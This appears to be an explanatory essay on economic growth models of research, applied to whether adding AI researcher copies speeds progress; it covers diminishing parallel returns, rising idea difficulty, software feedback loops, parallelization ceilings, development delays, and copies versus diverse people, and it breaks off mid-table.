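# Does adding more AI researchers speed up progress? Diminishing returns, harder ideas and identical copies

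## How economists model research and the number of researchers

Economists who study long-run growth treat new technology as something that researchers produce. Their models link the pace of progress to the number of researchers at work and to how much previous researchers have discovered. They built these models to explain why living standards in rich countries have risen by roughly 2 per cent a year for more than a century. Economists can now also use them to study AI systems, which have begun to do research. A company can start thousands of copies of one trained system in far less time than a university needs to train one scientist. Below, "researcher" means either a person or a running AI system.

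In one famous model, a laboratory that grows from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 advances a hundred times faster. The speedup is smaller in later models, and it also shrinks as the laboratory makes progress.

### Why ideas differ from goods

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) bases a theory of growth on the distinction between rival and nonrival goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's. A factory and an hour of an engineer's time are rival, but a design is nonrival. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory where 100 workers make 100,000 drives a year. To double production, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, its two factories would produce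 three times the original amount of storage from twice as much of every input.

In *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, Jones (2019) compares a computer with a computer program. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on the number of ideas per person.

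The same property has a less welcome side for anyone adding researchers. If one design is enough for every factory, a second team that arrives at the same design has added nothing. A second car is still a car, but a second discovery of the same drug is a duplicate. (In practice an independent repeat can raise confidence in a result. The growth models ignore that and count only what is new.)

Romer also contrasted designs with skills. The ability to add is rival, because the person who has it cannot be in two places at once and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A trained AI model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but each running copy uses hardware that no other copy can use at the same time.

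### The idea production function

Just as a production function for cars relates cars to workers and machines, an idea production function relates new ideas to research effort and to existing knowledge. Romer's version, with slightly simplified symbols, is:

dA/dt = δ L A

Here A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is its increase per year, L is research effort and δ is a constant. Romer measured effort by the researchers' education and training, while many later authors count researchers. A appears on the right-hand side because researchers build on earlier ideas. An engineer today may have no more schooling than one a hundred years ago, but can draw on a century of solved design problems.

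Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL, which depends only on research effort. A laboratory that improved by 2 per cent a year with 1,000 researchers would improve by 200 per cent a year with 100,000, indefinitely. Romer acknowledged that he made new ideas strictly proportional to A because it simplified the algebra, and that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities were running out, and saw no sign in recent history that they were.

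Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the data did contradict the model. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million in 1987, according to figures from Jones that the essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* quotes. Romer's equation implies a similar fivefold rise in the growth rate, and nothing like it happened. Jones kept Romer's structure but let the exponents vary. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the result is:

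dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level reached. Depending on the study it may be a count of designs, the productivity of an economy, or the amount of work a program does on fixed hardware.
- L is the number of researchers at work at the same time, and δ sets how productive each of them is.
- λ (lambda) describes parallel returns. At λ = 1, twice the researchers produce twice the progress. Below 1 they produce less than twice.
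- β (beta) describes idea difficulty, meaning how strongly the growth rate from a given research effort falls as A rises.

Many papers, including most of Jones's own, use φ (phi) for 1−β, so φ = 1 means β = 0 and a negative φ means β is above 1. Romer's model is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

When β is between 0 and 1, a researcher today adds more to the stock of ideas than a predecessor did, but a smaller percentage of it. At β = 1, the two add the same absolute amount. Above 1, today's researcher adds a smaller absolute amount. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) compares this case to a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If β were below 0, a constant number of researchers would produce accelerating growth. Jones and Vollrath reject this possibility in *Introduction to Economic Growth*, on the same evidence that counts against Romer's original version.

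The value of β also depends on how A is measured, so an estimate of β means little unless one knows which measure was used. If one analyst measures A and another measures its square, the second will find a β half as large from the same history. This is a practical problem because, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production*, for many measures of efficiency it is unclear whether to use the raw series, its logarithm or its exponential as A.

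### Overlap now and difficulty later

People often run λ and β together, because both make extra researchers look disappointing. They describe different problems.

λ concerns people who work at the same time. Jones and Vollrath liken it to traffic. Each driver ignores the small delay that one more car imposes on everyone else, and the delays add up. In research the delay takes the form of duplicated work, and economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. Ord adds the cost of coordination. Erdil and colleagues mention another possibility, that the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one already there, so a λ estimated from spending or headcount can include a fall in quality along with true overlap. They also cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to increasing research inputs, which suggests a λ well below 1.

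β concerns what earlier research has left to find. The simplest reason for rising difficulty is that researchers take the obvious ideas first. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* gives two more. An invention is worth having only if it beats the best existing one, so a random search succeeds less often as the best improves. And as knowledge accumulates, researchers must study longer to reach the frontier and specialise more narrowly once they get there, which makes it harder to connect distant fields.

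Suppose β = 1, so that a lone researcher always adds one unit a year, and λ = 0.5. A hundred researchers working for one year then add 10 units, the square root of 100, while one researcher working for a hundred years adds 100 units. Both cases use 100 researcher-years, so the tenfold difference is due entirely to overlap between researchers working at the same time.

If the number of researchers is fixed, overlap cannot change, but each doubling of A still takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, if the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 20 and the one after that 40. A laboratory can reduce overlap by dividing up its work better or by shrinking, but neither makes the remaining ideas easier to find.

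### What happens after a tenfold increase

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its A, starting at 1, is growing at 10 per cent a year, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Increasing the number of researchers to 10,000 and keeping it there immediately multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.5, or about 3.16, raising it from 10 per cent to 31.6 per cent. The growth rate then falls because, with β = 1, it is inversely proportional to A. Once A reaches 3.16, growth is back at 10 per cent, although the laboratory still has ten times as many researchers as it did at the start.

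| Years after the increase | Level with 1,000 researchers | Growth rate | Level with 10,000 researchers | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 7.7% | 1.95 | 16.2% |
| 6.8 | 1.68 | 5.9% | 3.16 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 3.00 | 3.3% | 7.32 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 6.00 | 1.7% | 16.81 | 1.9% |

The larger laboratory stays ahead permanently, and its lead in level slowly approaches a factor of 3.16, but its advantage in growth rate almost disappears. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. Jones and Vollrath get the same pattern for a whole economy when a subsidy permanently raises the share of the population that does research. Growth jumps, then gradually returns to its old rate, while technology stays permanently above the path it would otherwise have followed.

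Level effects can still be large, and they can follow one another for decades. American growth has looked fairly steady since the late nineteenth century, but *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) attributes only about 10 to 20 per cent of growth between 1950 and 1993 to population growth in the countries that produce ideas. It attributes 30 per cent to rising education and 50 per cent to the rising share of people in research. Neither can rise forever, so most of the growth in that period came from a long run of one-off increases that looked like a permanent growth rate.

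With the same parameters, growth is initially ten times faster when the laboratory goes from 1,000 researchers to 100,000. It returns to its old rate once A has risen tenfold, which takes nine years if growth was 10 per cent a year before the expansion.

### Steady growth from a growing number of researchers

Growth at a constant rate needs a research workforce that keeps expanding. To see how fast it must expand, divide the equation by A:

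growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

This stays constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If L grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. If A grows at rate g, the bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives:

g = λn / β

With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a workforce that grows by 4 per cent a year, A grows by 2 per cent a year. Growth returns to this rate over time. If A grows faster, the difficulty of finding ideas rises by more than the growing workforce can offset, so growth slows. The reverse happens if A grows more slowly. If the workforce stops growing (n = 0), the growth rate of A falls towards zero, but A keeps rising. Jones and Vollrath give the example of a constant workforce that finds 100 new ideas every year, which are a smaller fraction of the stock each year.

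Only the ratio λ/β appears in the formula. Erdil and colleagues write it as r and, following earlier work, call it the returns to research effort. A long record of steady growth can be enough to estimate the ratio, but it provides almost no information about λ and β separately. Their separate values matter when the number of researchers rises suddenly. A field with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 has the same ratio as a field with λ = 1 and β = 2, so the two would grow at the same rate as long as their workforces expanded at the same steady rate. If both start at 10 per cent growth and the number of researchers then increases a hundredfold, the growth rate rises tenfold in the first field and a hundredfold in the second. A eventually reaches ten times its starting level in both, but this takes about nine years in the first field and five in the second.

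For human researchers, n cannot exceed population growth forever, because the share of people who work in research cannot rise above 100%. Long-run growth in the model therefore depends on population growth. Jones recounts in *Growth and Ideas* that William Nordhaus, who derived this conclusion in 1969, called it a "peculiar result". Edmund Phelps, who had derived it three years earlier, came to believe it, and wrote that he would not halve past populations for fear of losing Mozart. Phelps was thinking of exceptional individuals, whom a larger population is more likely to contain. The equation doesn't capture this, because L counts researchers as interchangeable. The number of AI researchers is not tied to population, since it can grow with hardware and, in Ord's version of the model, with the efficiency of the software those researchers are improving.

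Several economists objected to the idea that growth must fade without population growth. Jones (1998) compares their models with the competing ones in *Growth*. In their models, a larger population creates proportionally more product lines, and the added researchers spread across them. The number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. Progress can therefore continue with a constant population, and a permanent rise in the share of people doing research raises the growth rate permanently.

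Jones replies that the result requires two exact coincidences. The number of product lines must grow at the same rate as population, and research within each line must follow Romer's β = 0. If product lines multiply more slowly than people, research teams grow and growth accelerates, which is the prediction that discredited Romer's version. If they multiply faster, teams shrink until only the part of growth that depends on population is left. The reply is strong, and the declines in research productivity that economists have since measured also count against β = 0. But the rival models account for how researchers are divided among lines of work, which a single L does not. A laboratory that puts 99,000 new researchers on its existing problems has the same headcount as one that uses them to open ninety-nine new lines of work, but there is no reason to expect the same λ.

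### When researchers need equipment

The models so far treat researchers as the only input that can be added. Real laboratories also need instruments, materials or computing power, so the effect of adding researchers depends on how well they can substitute for these other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a laboratory uses when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A low σ means that a laboratory cannot easily replace one input with the other.

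Imagine ten chemists and ten instruments that together complete 10 experiments a day, with both inputs equally important. The laboratory hires 90 more chemists and buys no instruments. The standard formula with a constant σ gives these results:

| σ | Experiments a day with 100 chemists | Ceiling with unlimited chemists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every chemist needs an instrument) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 |
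| 1 | 32 | none |
| Unlimited (chemists can do the instruments' work by hand) | 55 | none |

At σ = 0.5 the output is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, 2 / (1/100 + 1/10), or about 18. It cannot pass 20, however many chemists are added. The main difference from overlap is that the scarce input sets a ceiling when σ is below 1. Overlap sets no ceiling, so with λ = 0.5 each hundredfold increase in researchers still multiplies the pace by ten. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones makes a similar point when summarising his paper with Philippe Aghion and Ben Jones on AI and growth, writing that growth may be constrained by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

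The two effects are easy to confuse in data. At σ = 1, ten times as many chemists produce 3.16 times the output, the same as λ = 0.5 would give. An analyst who counted only chemists would conclude that they were duplicating one another's work, when they were actually short of instruments. The remedy also differs, since ten times as many instruments would restore the full tenfold gain. Erdil and colleagues warn that in software, a study that counts only researchers can miss the contribution of growing computing power for experiments. If σ were 0.5 there, a laboratory that went from 1,000 to 100,000 researchers on its old hardware would work slightly less than twice as fast, even if no researcher duplicated another's work.

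## Theory: what happens when researchers are software

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers can make discoveries that directly add to their own number, because they can help improve the software they run on. If a laboratory finds a way to run the same AI system on half the hardware, it can run twice as many copies, and those copies can look for further efficiency improvements.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI systems that match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading developer's present hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. For progress to accelerate, however, a large workforce must also grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new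 ideas.

### A workforce that grows with its own discoveries

From here on, A stands for software efficiency, the amount of AI work of a given quality that a fixed amount of hardware can do. C is the amount of hardware a laboratory uses to run AI researchers. The number it can run is:

L = C·A

If hardware runs 1,000 copies when A = 1, it runs 2,000 when A = 2. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec built similar feedback into their equations decades ago. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is among the recent work that weighs this feedback against diminishing returns.

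Substituting C·A for L in the idea production function gives:

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A in this last equation would be −β, so growth would slow as A rose. The feedback adds λ to that exponent. On fixed hardware, growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β (r = λ/β > 1), stays steady if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

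Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If β = 0.5, this factor is 1.07 when λ = 0.6 and 0.93 when λ = 0.4. The 7 per cent change compounds with each doubling. The table shows how many years repeated doublings of A take if β = 0.5 and the first takes one year.

| Doublings of A | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
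| 20 | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |
| No limit | 14.9 | never | never |

In the λ = 0.6 column, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 14.9 years. On a graph, A rises towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote or a finite-time singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual view is that the equation may describe part of the rise well but stop being accurate before the asymptote.

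The literature uses r for different quantities. Here it always means λ/β, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. In the first column of the table, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable.

Because L = C·A, doubling A has to mean doubling the number of copies that the same hardware can run. The value of β depends on this scale, so an analyst who measures A in some other way has to convert the result before comparing λ with β.

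Hardware affects the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates, because C appears in the growth equation only as a multiplier. With λ = 0.6, doubling a laboratory's hardware immediately makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, but if r is below 1, progress then starts to slow again. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which improvements take time to make research more productive. In that model, more computing power or researcher effort speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. Whether progress is self-amplifying depends on how much each improvement raises later research productivity compared with how much harder it makes the next improvement.

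### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The equation L = C·A counts only AI researchers and assumes they can do every part of the job. A measures how efficiently they run, so a rise in A adds researchers without making them more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

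The model may also be too optimistic. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that it treats researchers as a single stock, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

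Tadepalli divides research into many tasks. AI can do some of them and only people can do the rest. The model keeps two kinds of progress apart:

- Efficiency is the research output from a unit of hardware on tasks that AI can already do. Each 1 per cent rise in the level of AI technology raises it by η per cent.
- Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Each 1 per cent rise in the level of technology shrinks the remaining, human-only share by μ per cent.

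With hardware and the number of human researchers both fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

λη > β

λμ > (1−σ)β

The first condition is the familiar one, and becomes λ > β when η = 1. The second is about the work left for people. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli takes to be below 1. With σ = 0.5, if AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises total research effort to at most 4 times what people could manage alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is 100 times, and at 99 per cent it is 10,000 times.

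Acceleration can therefore continue while people still do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, that share has to fall by about a quarter every time the technology level doubles. If AI stopped learning new tasks, research effort would approach a ceiling as more copies were added. If AI learned new tasks but still needed as much computing power to run, the laboratory would have to spread the same hardware over more tasks.

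This answers the objection about students better than the single-stock model does, but only partly. An AI system in the model either can or cannot do a task, and among systems that can, a larger number can still make up for lower quality. Tadepalli also counts only the hardware that runs AI researchers, and ignores that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow them down.

### A ceiling on parallel work

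With any constant λ above zero, a laboratory can reach any speed of progress if it has enough researchers. This mattered little when the number of researchers grew by a few per cent a year, but it becomes very important if a laboratory can go from thousands of researchers to millions.

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the assumption is implausible. One example is a robot factory trying to raise its own productivity. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the effort. Someone has to find a possible improvement, implement it and test it, probably several times over, to get a better factory. The standard equation contains no such limit. If productivity normally doubles once a year and λ = 0.6, the equation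 implies that 74 million times as many engineers could double it in ten minutes.

Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and put the results back together. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If P is the number of researchers that a laboratory can use productively at once, then:

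effective research effort = min(L, P)

The rate of progress depends on how many researchers a laboratory has or how many it can use at once, whichever is smaller. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and λ = 0.6 adds enough copies to reach a million. With no ceiling, progress becomes 63 times faster. If the laboratory can use only 20,000 researchers at once, progress becomes 6 times faster, and the other 980,000 contribute nothing.

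Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. First, some computations in an experiment have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More hardware lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes technological advances such as faster chips. Second, a laboratory can't skip the sequence by trying every possibility at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions to test.

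The other reason is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can make plans that do not overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Copies have real advantages here, since new ones can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell thinks that the change from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. After that, a laboratory would have to do research to raise it further. (Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which Trammell considers a severe limitation today.)

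The long-run effect depends on how quickly P rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as the number of researchers, the conventional result stands. If P grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit but takes longer. If P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but cannot keep it rising forever.

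A simplified version shows where the boundaries lie. Suppose that P rises in proportion to A^p. Once the ceiling binds, P replaces L in the idea production function, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λp−β). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5:

| p | Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.07 | Acceleration, as in the conventional model |
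| 0.9 | 1.03 | Slower acceleration |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | Growth slows |

In this version, r > 1 is no longer enough to keep progress accelerating, because p must also exceed 1/r. A field with r only slightly above 1 would stop accelerating if P lagged even a little behind the number of copies.

Estimates of r from past data are still useful if there is a ceiling. If r is below 1, a software feedback loop on fixed inputs will not accelerate without limit in Trammell's model either. If r is above 1, the estimate does not settle whether it will. Trammell thinks that in the past, progress was usually limited more by a shortage of researchers than by how many could work in parallel. If so, historical data come mostly from periods when the ceiling did not limit progress, and are little help in estimating where it is.

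Nobody has measured the ceiling well enough to say which case applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and recording when extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Fixing the period helps separate the effect of working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder over time.

A sharp cutoff is also only an approximation, since the 20,001st researcher is probably worth just a little less than the 20,000th. And the ceiling limits only the number of useful researchers, so a laboratory could still make each of its 20,000 better. Trammell names this as a separate way automation could speed up research, and adds that AI researchers, unlike people, will presumably not leave to start a competitor.

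### The time around the loop

The equation for software feedback also makes the simplifying assumption that an improvement produces additional researchers as soon as it is found. A real laboratory has to test the improvement, build it into a new system and deploy that system, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run alone can take three months or more. Ord calls the time one trip around this feedback loop takes the generation time.

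Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also has a generation time. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. Listeners barely notice the steps, so a smooth equation works well. When the steps last months, a smooth equation can give the wrong kind of growth.

Ord replaces the smooth equation with one that moves in steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

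Here n counts trips around the loop and f(A) is the gain from one trip. Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 10. After one trip A is 110, after two it is 12,210, and after three it is about 149 million. Under the smooth equation dA/dt = A², A grows to infinity in a finite time. If each trip takes three months, A stays finite at any given time, because only four trips fit into a year and each adds a finite amount, however large f is.

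The laboratory would reach an asymptote only if it completed infinitely many steps in a finite time. In Solomonoff's example, AI researchers double computer speeds in two years and then work twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years. If the steps shrink more slowly, taking 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

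Ord proves that a loop in this setting reaches an asymptote if and only if the durations of all its steps add up to a finite time and the gains from all its steps add up to infinity. A loop whose nth step takes 1/n years never reaches an asymptote, even if every step multiplies A by 2^A, but one whose nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years does, even if the nth step adds only 1/n to A.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that a laboratory could shorten the loop without limit. An AI agent may need only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But improving the methods used in the main phase of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so their gains would probably run out if everything else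 stayed the same.

There is a kind of growth between exponential growth and growth towards an asymptote. Ord's example is:

dA/dt = A log A

This equation squares A at regular intervals. Starting from 2, A goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. A eventually overtakes any exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord suggests that such growth could arise if A researchers each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because each benefited slightly from the others' work. Such growth is rare in smooth equations, and a little duplication or rising difficulty would be enough to prevent it.

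With a fixed delay, it becomes the normal result of r > 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if improvements take a time D to come back as additional research effort, log A eventually grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With r = 1.2, the total number of times A has doubled would roughly double each year if the delay were three months, and grow about ninefold each year if it were one month.

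Burtsev finds that more research effort speeds up amplification, but only up to a maximum rate that depends on the length of the development cycle. To go faster, a laboratory has to shorten the cycle. Burtsev adds that limits on parallel work and coordination may take effect earlier, in which case Trammell's ceiling would apply.

Ord describes one plausible course of events, in which progress starts out exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the loop cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it later levels off as the room for improvement runs out. This assumes that each trip around the loop multiplies A by about the same factor. The standard equation does not include the final levelling-off, because a constant β makes ideas harder to find but never exhausts them.

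Progress could still be fast without an asymptote. Ord points out that AI researchers who only made everything ten times faster would deliver a decade of human progress every year.

It would also be hard to tell from early data which kind of growth was under way. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would have no asymptote, though many people would take it for growth towards one. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited period are only weak evidence about where the process will end.

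Even detecting that growth is accelerating may take a while. Li and colleagues treat improvements as random events and ask how many an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth. If λ − β = 0.1, each improvement raises A by 1 per cent and the observer accepts a 5 per cent risk of error, their formula gives about 320 improvements. By then A has risen 24-fold and growth is 37 per cent faster than at the start. A real observer would probably need more, since the formula assumes that the observer sees every improvement and knows in advance the starting rate and the size of the possible acceleration.

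In the version of their model without delay, A reaches infinity in finite time if r is above 1 and never does otherwise. Randomness doesn't change this threshold, but it makes the date when A reaches infinity uncertain. As that date approaches, the uncertainty remains the same fraction of the time left.

### Spillovers between fields

The discussion so far has covered only AI software, usually on fixed hardware. That is too narrow over several years, because better software can help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more research of every kind.

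*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. This creates a technological feedback loop between research sectors. There is also an economic feedback loop, because higher output pays for more research. For growth to be faster than exponential in the model, the two loops together must be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

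Spillovers can make two fields accelerate even if each would slow down on its own. Suppose software and chip design each have λ − β = −0.1, so that each doubling of a field's level multiplies its own growth rate by 0.93. Suppose also that each doubling in one field raises the other's growth rate by 15 per cent. If the two advance together, each doubling multiplies both growth rates by 0.93 × 1.15, or about 1.07, so both fields accelerate. An analyst who studied either field alone would find r below 1 and expect that field to slow.

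The same can happen between laboratories. Suppose, in Burtsev's model, that an improvement at either of two rival laboratories leads, one development cycle later, to another 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but the total across both is 1.1, so their combined gains grow each cycle. Laboratories can pass on improvements by publishing, sharing software or tools, and hiring one another's staff. A company that keeps its methods secret may therefore slow the whole field, even if secrecy helps the company.

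Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI fully automates software research and automates 5 per cent in other sectors, and it reaches a singularity within six years. They report that tasks that remain hard to automate do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

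The six-year figure is less convincing than the general condition. Ord argues that a model can reach a singularity only if some of its feedback has no minimum delay. Software improvements may feed back quickly, but better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Adding realistic delays would remove the singularity, though growth could still be faster than exponential. The case for counting spillovers does not depend on the six-year figure. If progress in chips or in the wider economy feeds back into AI research, a value of r estimated from software alone understates how much adding AI researchers can speed up progress.

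## Theory: identical copies compared with varied people

The growth models include the number of researchers but not the differences between them. Human researchers differ in ability, training and habits of thought, while copies of one AI model start out the same. People who work on growth models disagree about whether a thousand copies are worth more or less than a thousand different people.

### Copying one talented engineer

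A short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum about the paper *Rebooting the Singularity* covers most of the disagreement. The paper is by Tom Davidson of Forethought and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who posts on the forum as cdkg. Their growth model uses a parameter, γ (gamma), to link the number of AI researchers (L) to effective compute, which is hardware (C) multiplied by software efficiency (A). The default value, γ = 1, gives L = C·A.

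With γ as an exponent, that equation becomes:

L = (C·A)^γ

L now counts AI researchers by the number of human researchers they are worth. The idea production function then makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(γλ−β), so progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if γ is above 1/r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, γ has to exceed 0.83, which means that ten times as many copies must be worth more than about 6.8 times as many human researchers.

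A critic objected to the default value, arguing that two people bring different ideas and backgrounds to a job, while two copies of an AI system are identical. The critic also pointed to results from OpenAI in which accuracy rose by equal steps only when computing power grew exponentially. One author replied that a laboratory would copy an AI researcher to work on several questions at once, not to get a more accurate answer to one question.

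The author then described Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher at a leading laboratory, and a machine that can duplicate her. Her copies would start with the same ideas and training as Ava, but engineers can retrain and think of new things. A laboratory that hires more people instead draws on a limited pool, so its later hires are on average worse than Ava. The author conceded that γ = 1 is not true by definition, but was confident that it is approximately right.

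The critic accepted that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but argued that a large company staffed only by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with her blind spots built into everything it did. The critic also asked whether five instances of ChatGPT would produce final ideas five times as good.

Both arguments can be right, because the author was adding up the work that a group completes, while the critic was asking how good its best idea is. But the author's argument shows only that copies may be better than new hires, not that doubling the number of copies doubles the work done. Copies avoid the fall in quality that estimates of λ from human workforces may include, but they may duplicate one another's work more than people do. These differences have opposite effects on γ, and the Ava example doesn't show which effect is larger.

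### When every contribution counts

Suppose that ability has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most people are then fairly close to the median and a few are far above it. Suppose also that someone 3.1 standard deviations above the median, roughly the best person in a thousand, is worth 3.7 median researchers. (The 3.7 comes from forecasting work on AI research and serves here only as an illustration.)

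These two numbers determine the whole distribution. The average researcher contributes as much as 1.09 median ones, because the few very able people pull the average up. If contributions simply add up, 1,000 people drawn at random do the work of 1,093 median researchers, and 1,000 copies of the exceptional person do the work of 3,700, which is 3.4 times as much.

But laboratories try not to hire at random. The next table shows a laboratory that ranks 10,000 people perfectly and hires the best first.

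| People hired | Average ability | Total, in median researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 311 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2,132 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 10,931 |

In the example, a hundred times as many people do only 35 times as much work, even though nobody duplicates anyone else's. An economist who saw only the headcount would estimate λ at about 0.77. Real employers rank applicants less accurately than the example assumes, so quality should fall more gently as they hire more people. Economists have looked for this decline in workforce data.

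The advantage of copying therefore grows with the size of the team. A team of 1,000 copies does 1.7 times as much as the best 1,000 people in the pool, and 10,000 copies do 3.4 times as much as all 10,000 people. A small laboratory that already hires well gains fairly little per head from copying its best researcher.

Karnofsky's 2021 essay *The Duplicator* makes the most ambitious case for copying. It imagines a machine that instantly copies any adult, including their memories and skills. Karnofsky argues that much of today's economy revolves around a few people whose time is scarce, with many others employed to save it. One example is Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Copies of Doudna could pursue every experiment she has no time for. They could also train in physics, chemistry and computer science, and then work with one another.

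The example makes a stronger case than headcount alone would, because Doudna's copies do not stay the same. Karnofsky says something similar about the singer Beyoncé, whose copies could live different lives and specialise in different genres. Listeners would probably prefer one copy's music to the original's, and that copy could then duplicate herself. Copying in this way can raise the quality of the best work as well as the total amount, but only if the copies have time to diverge and someone can tell which has become better.

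The calculation also assumes that the original researcher is very good. Copies of a mediocre researcher would each contribute less, and if Tadepalli is right about students and star researchers, no number of copies would make up the difference.

### When only the best counts

The value of separate research contributions does not always add up. If a thousand teams each design a faster training method, and the methods can't be combined, a laboratory will use the fastest and discard the other 999. The value of the group is then the value of its best member or best idea.

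With the same lognormal distribution, the typical (median) ability of the best person in a group is:

| People drawn at random | Ability of the best one | Gain from the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | |
| 100 | 2.8 | 50% |
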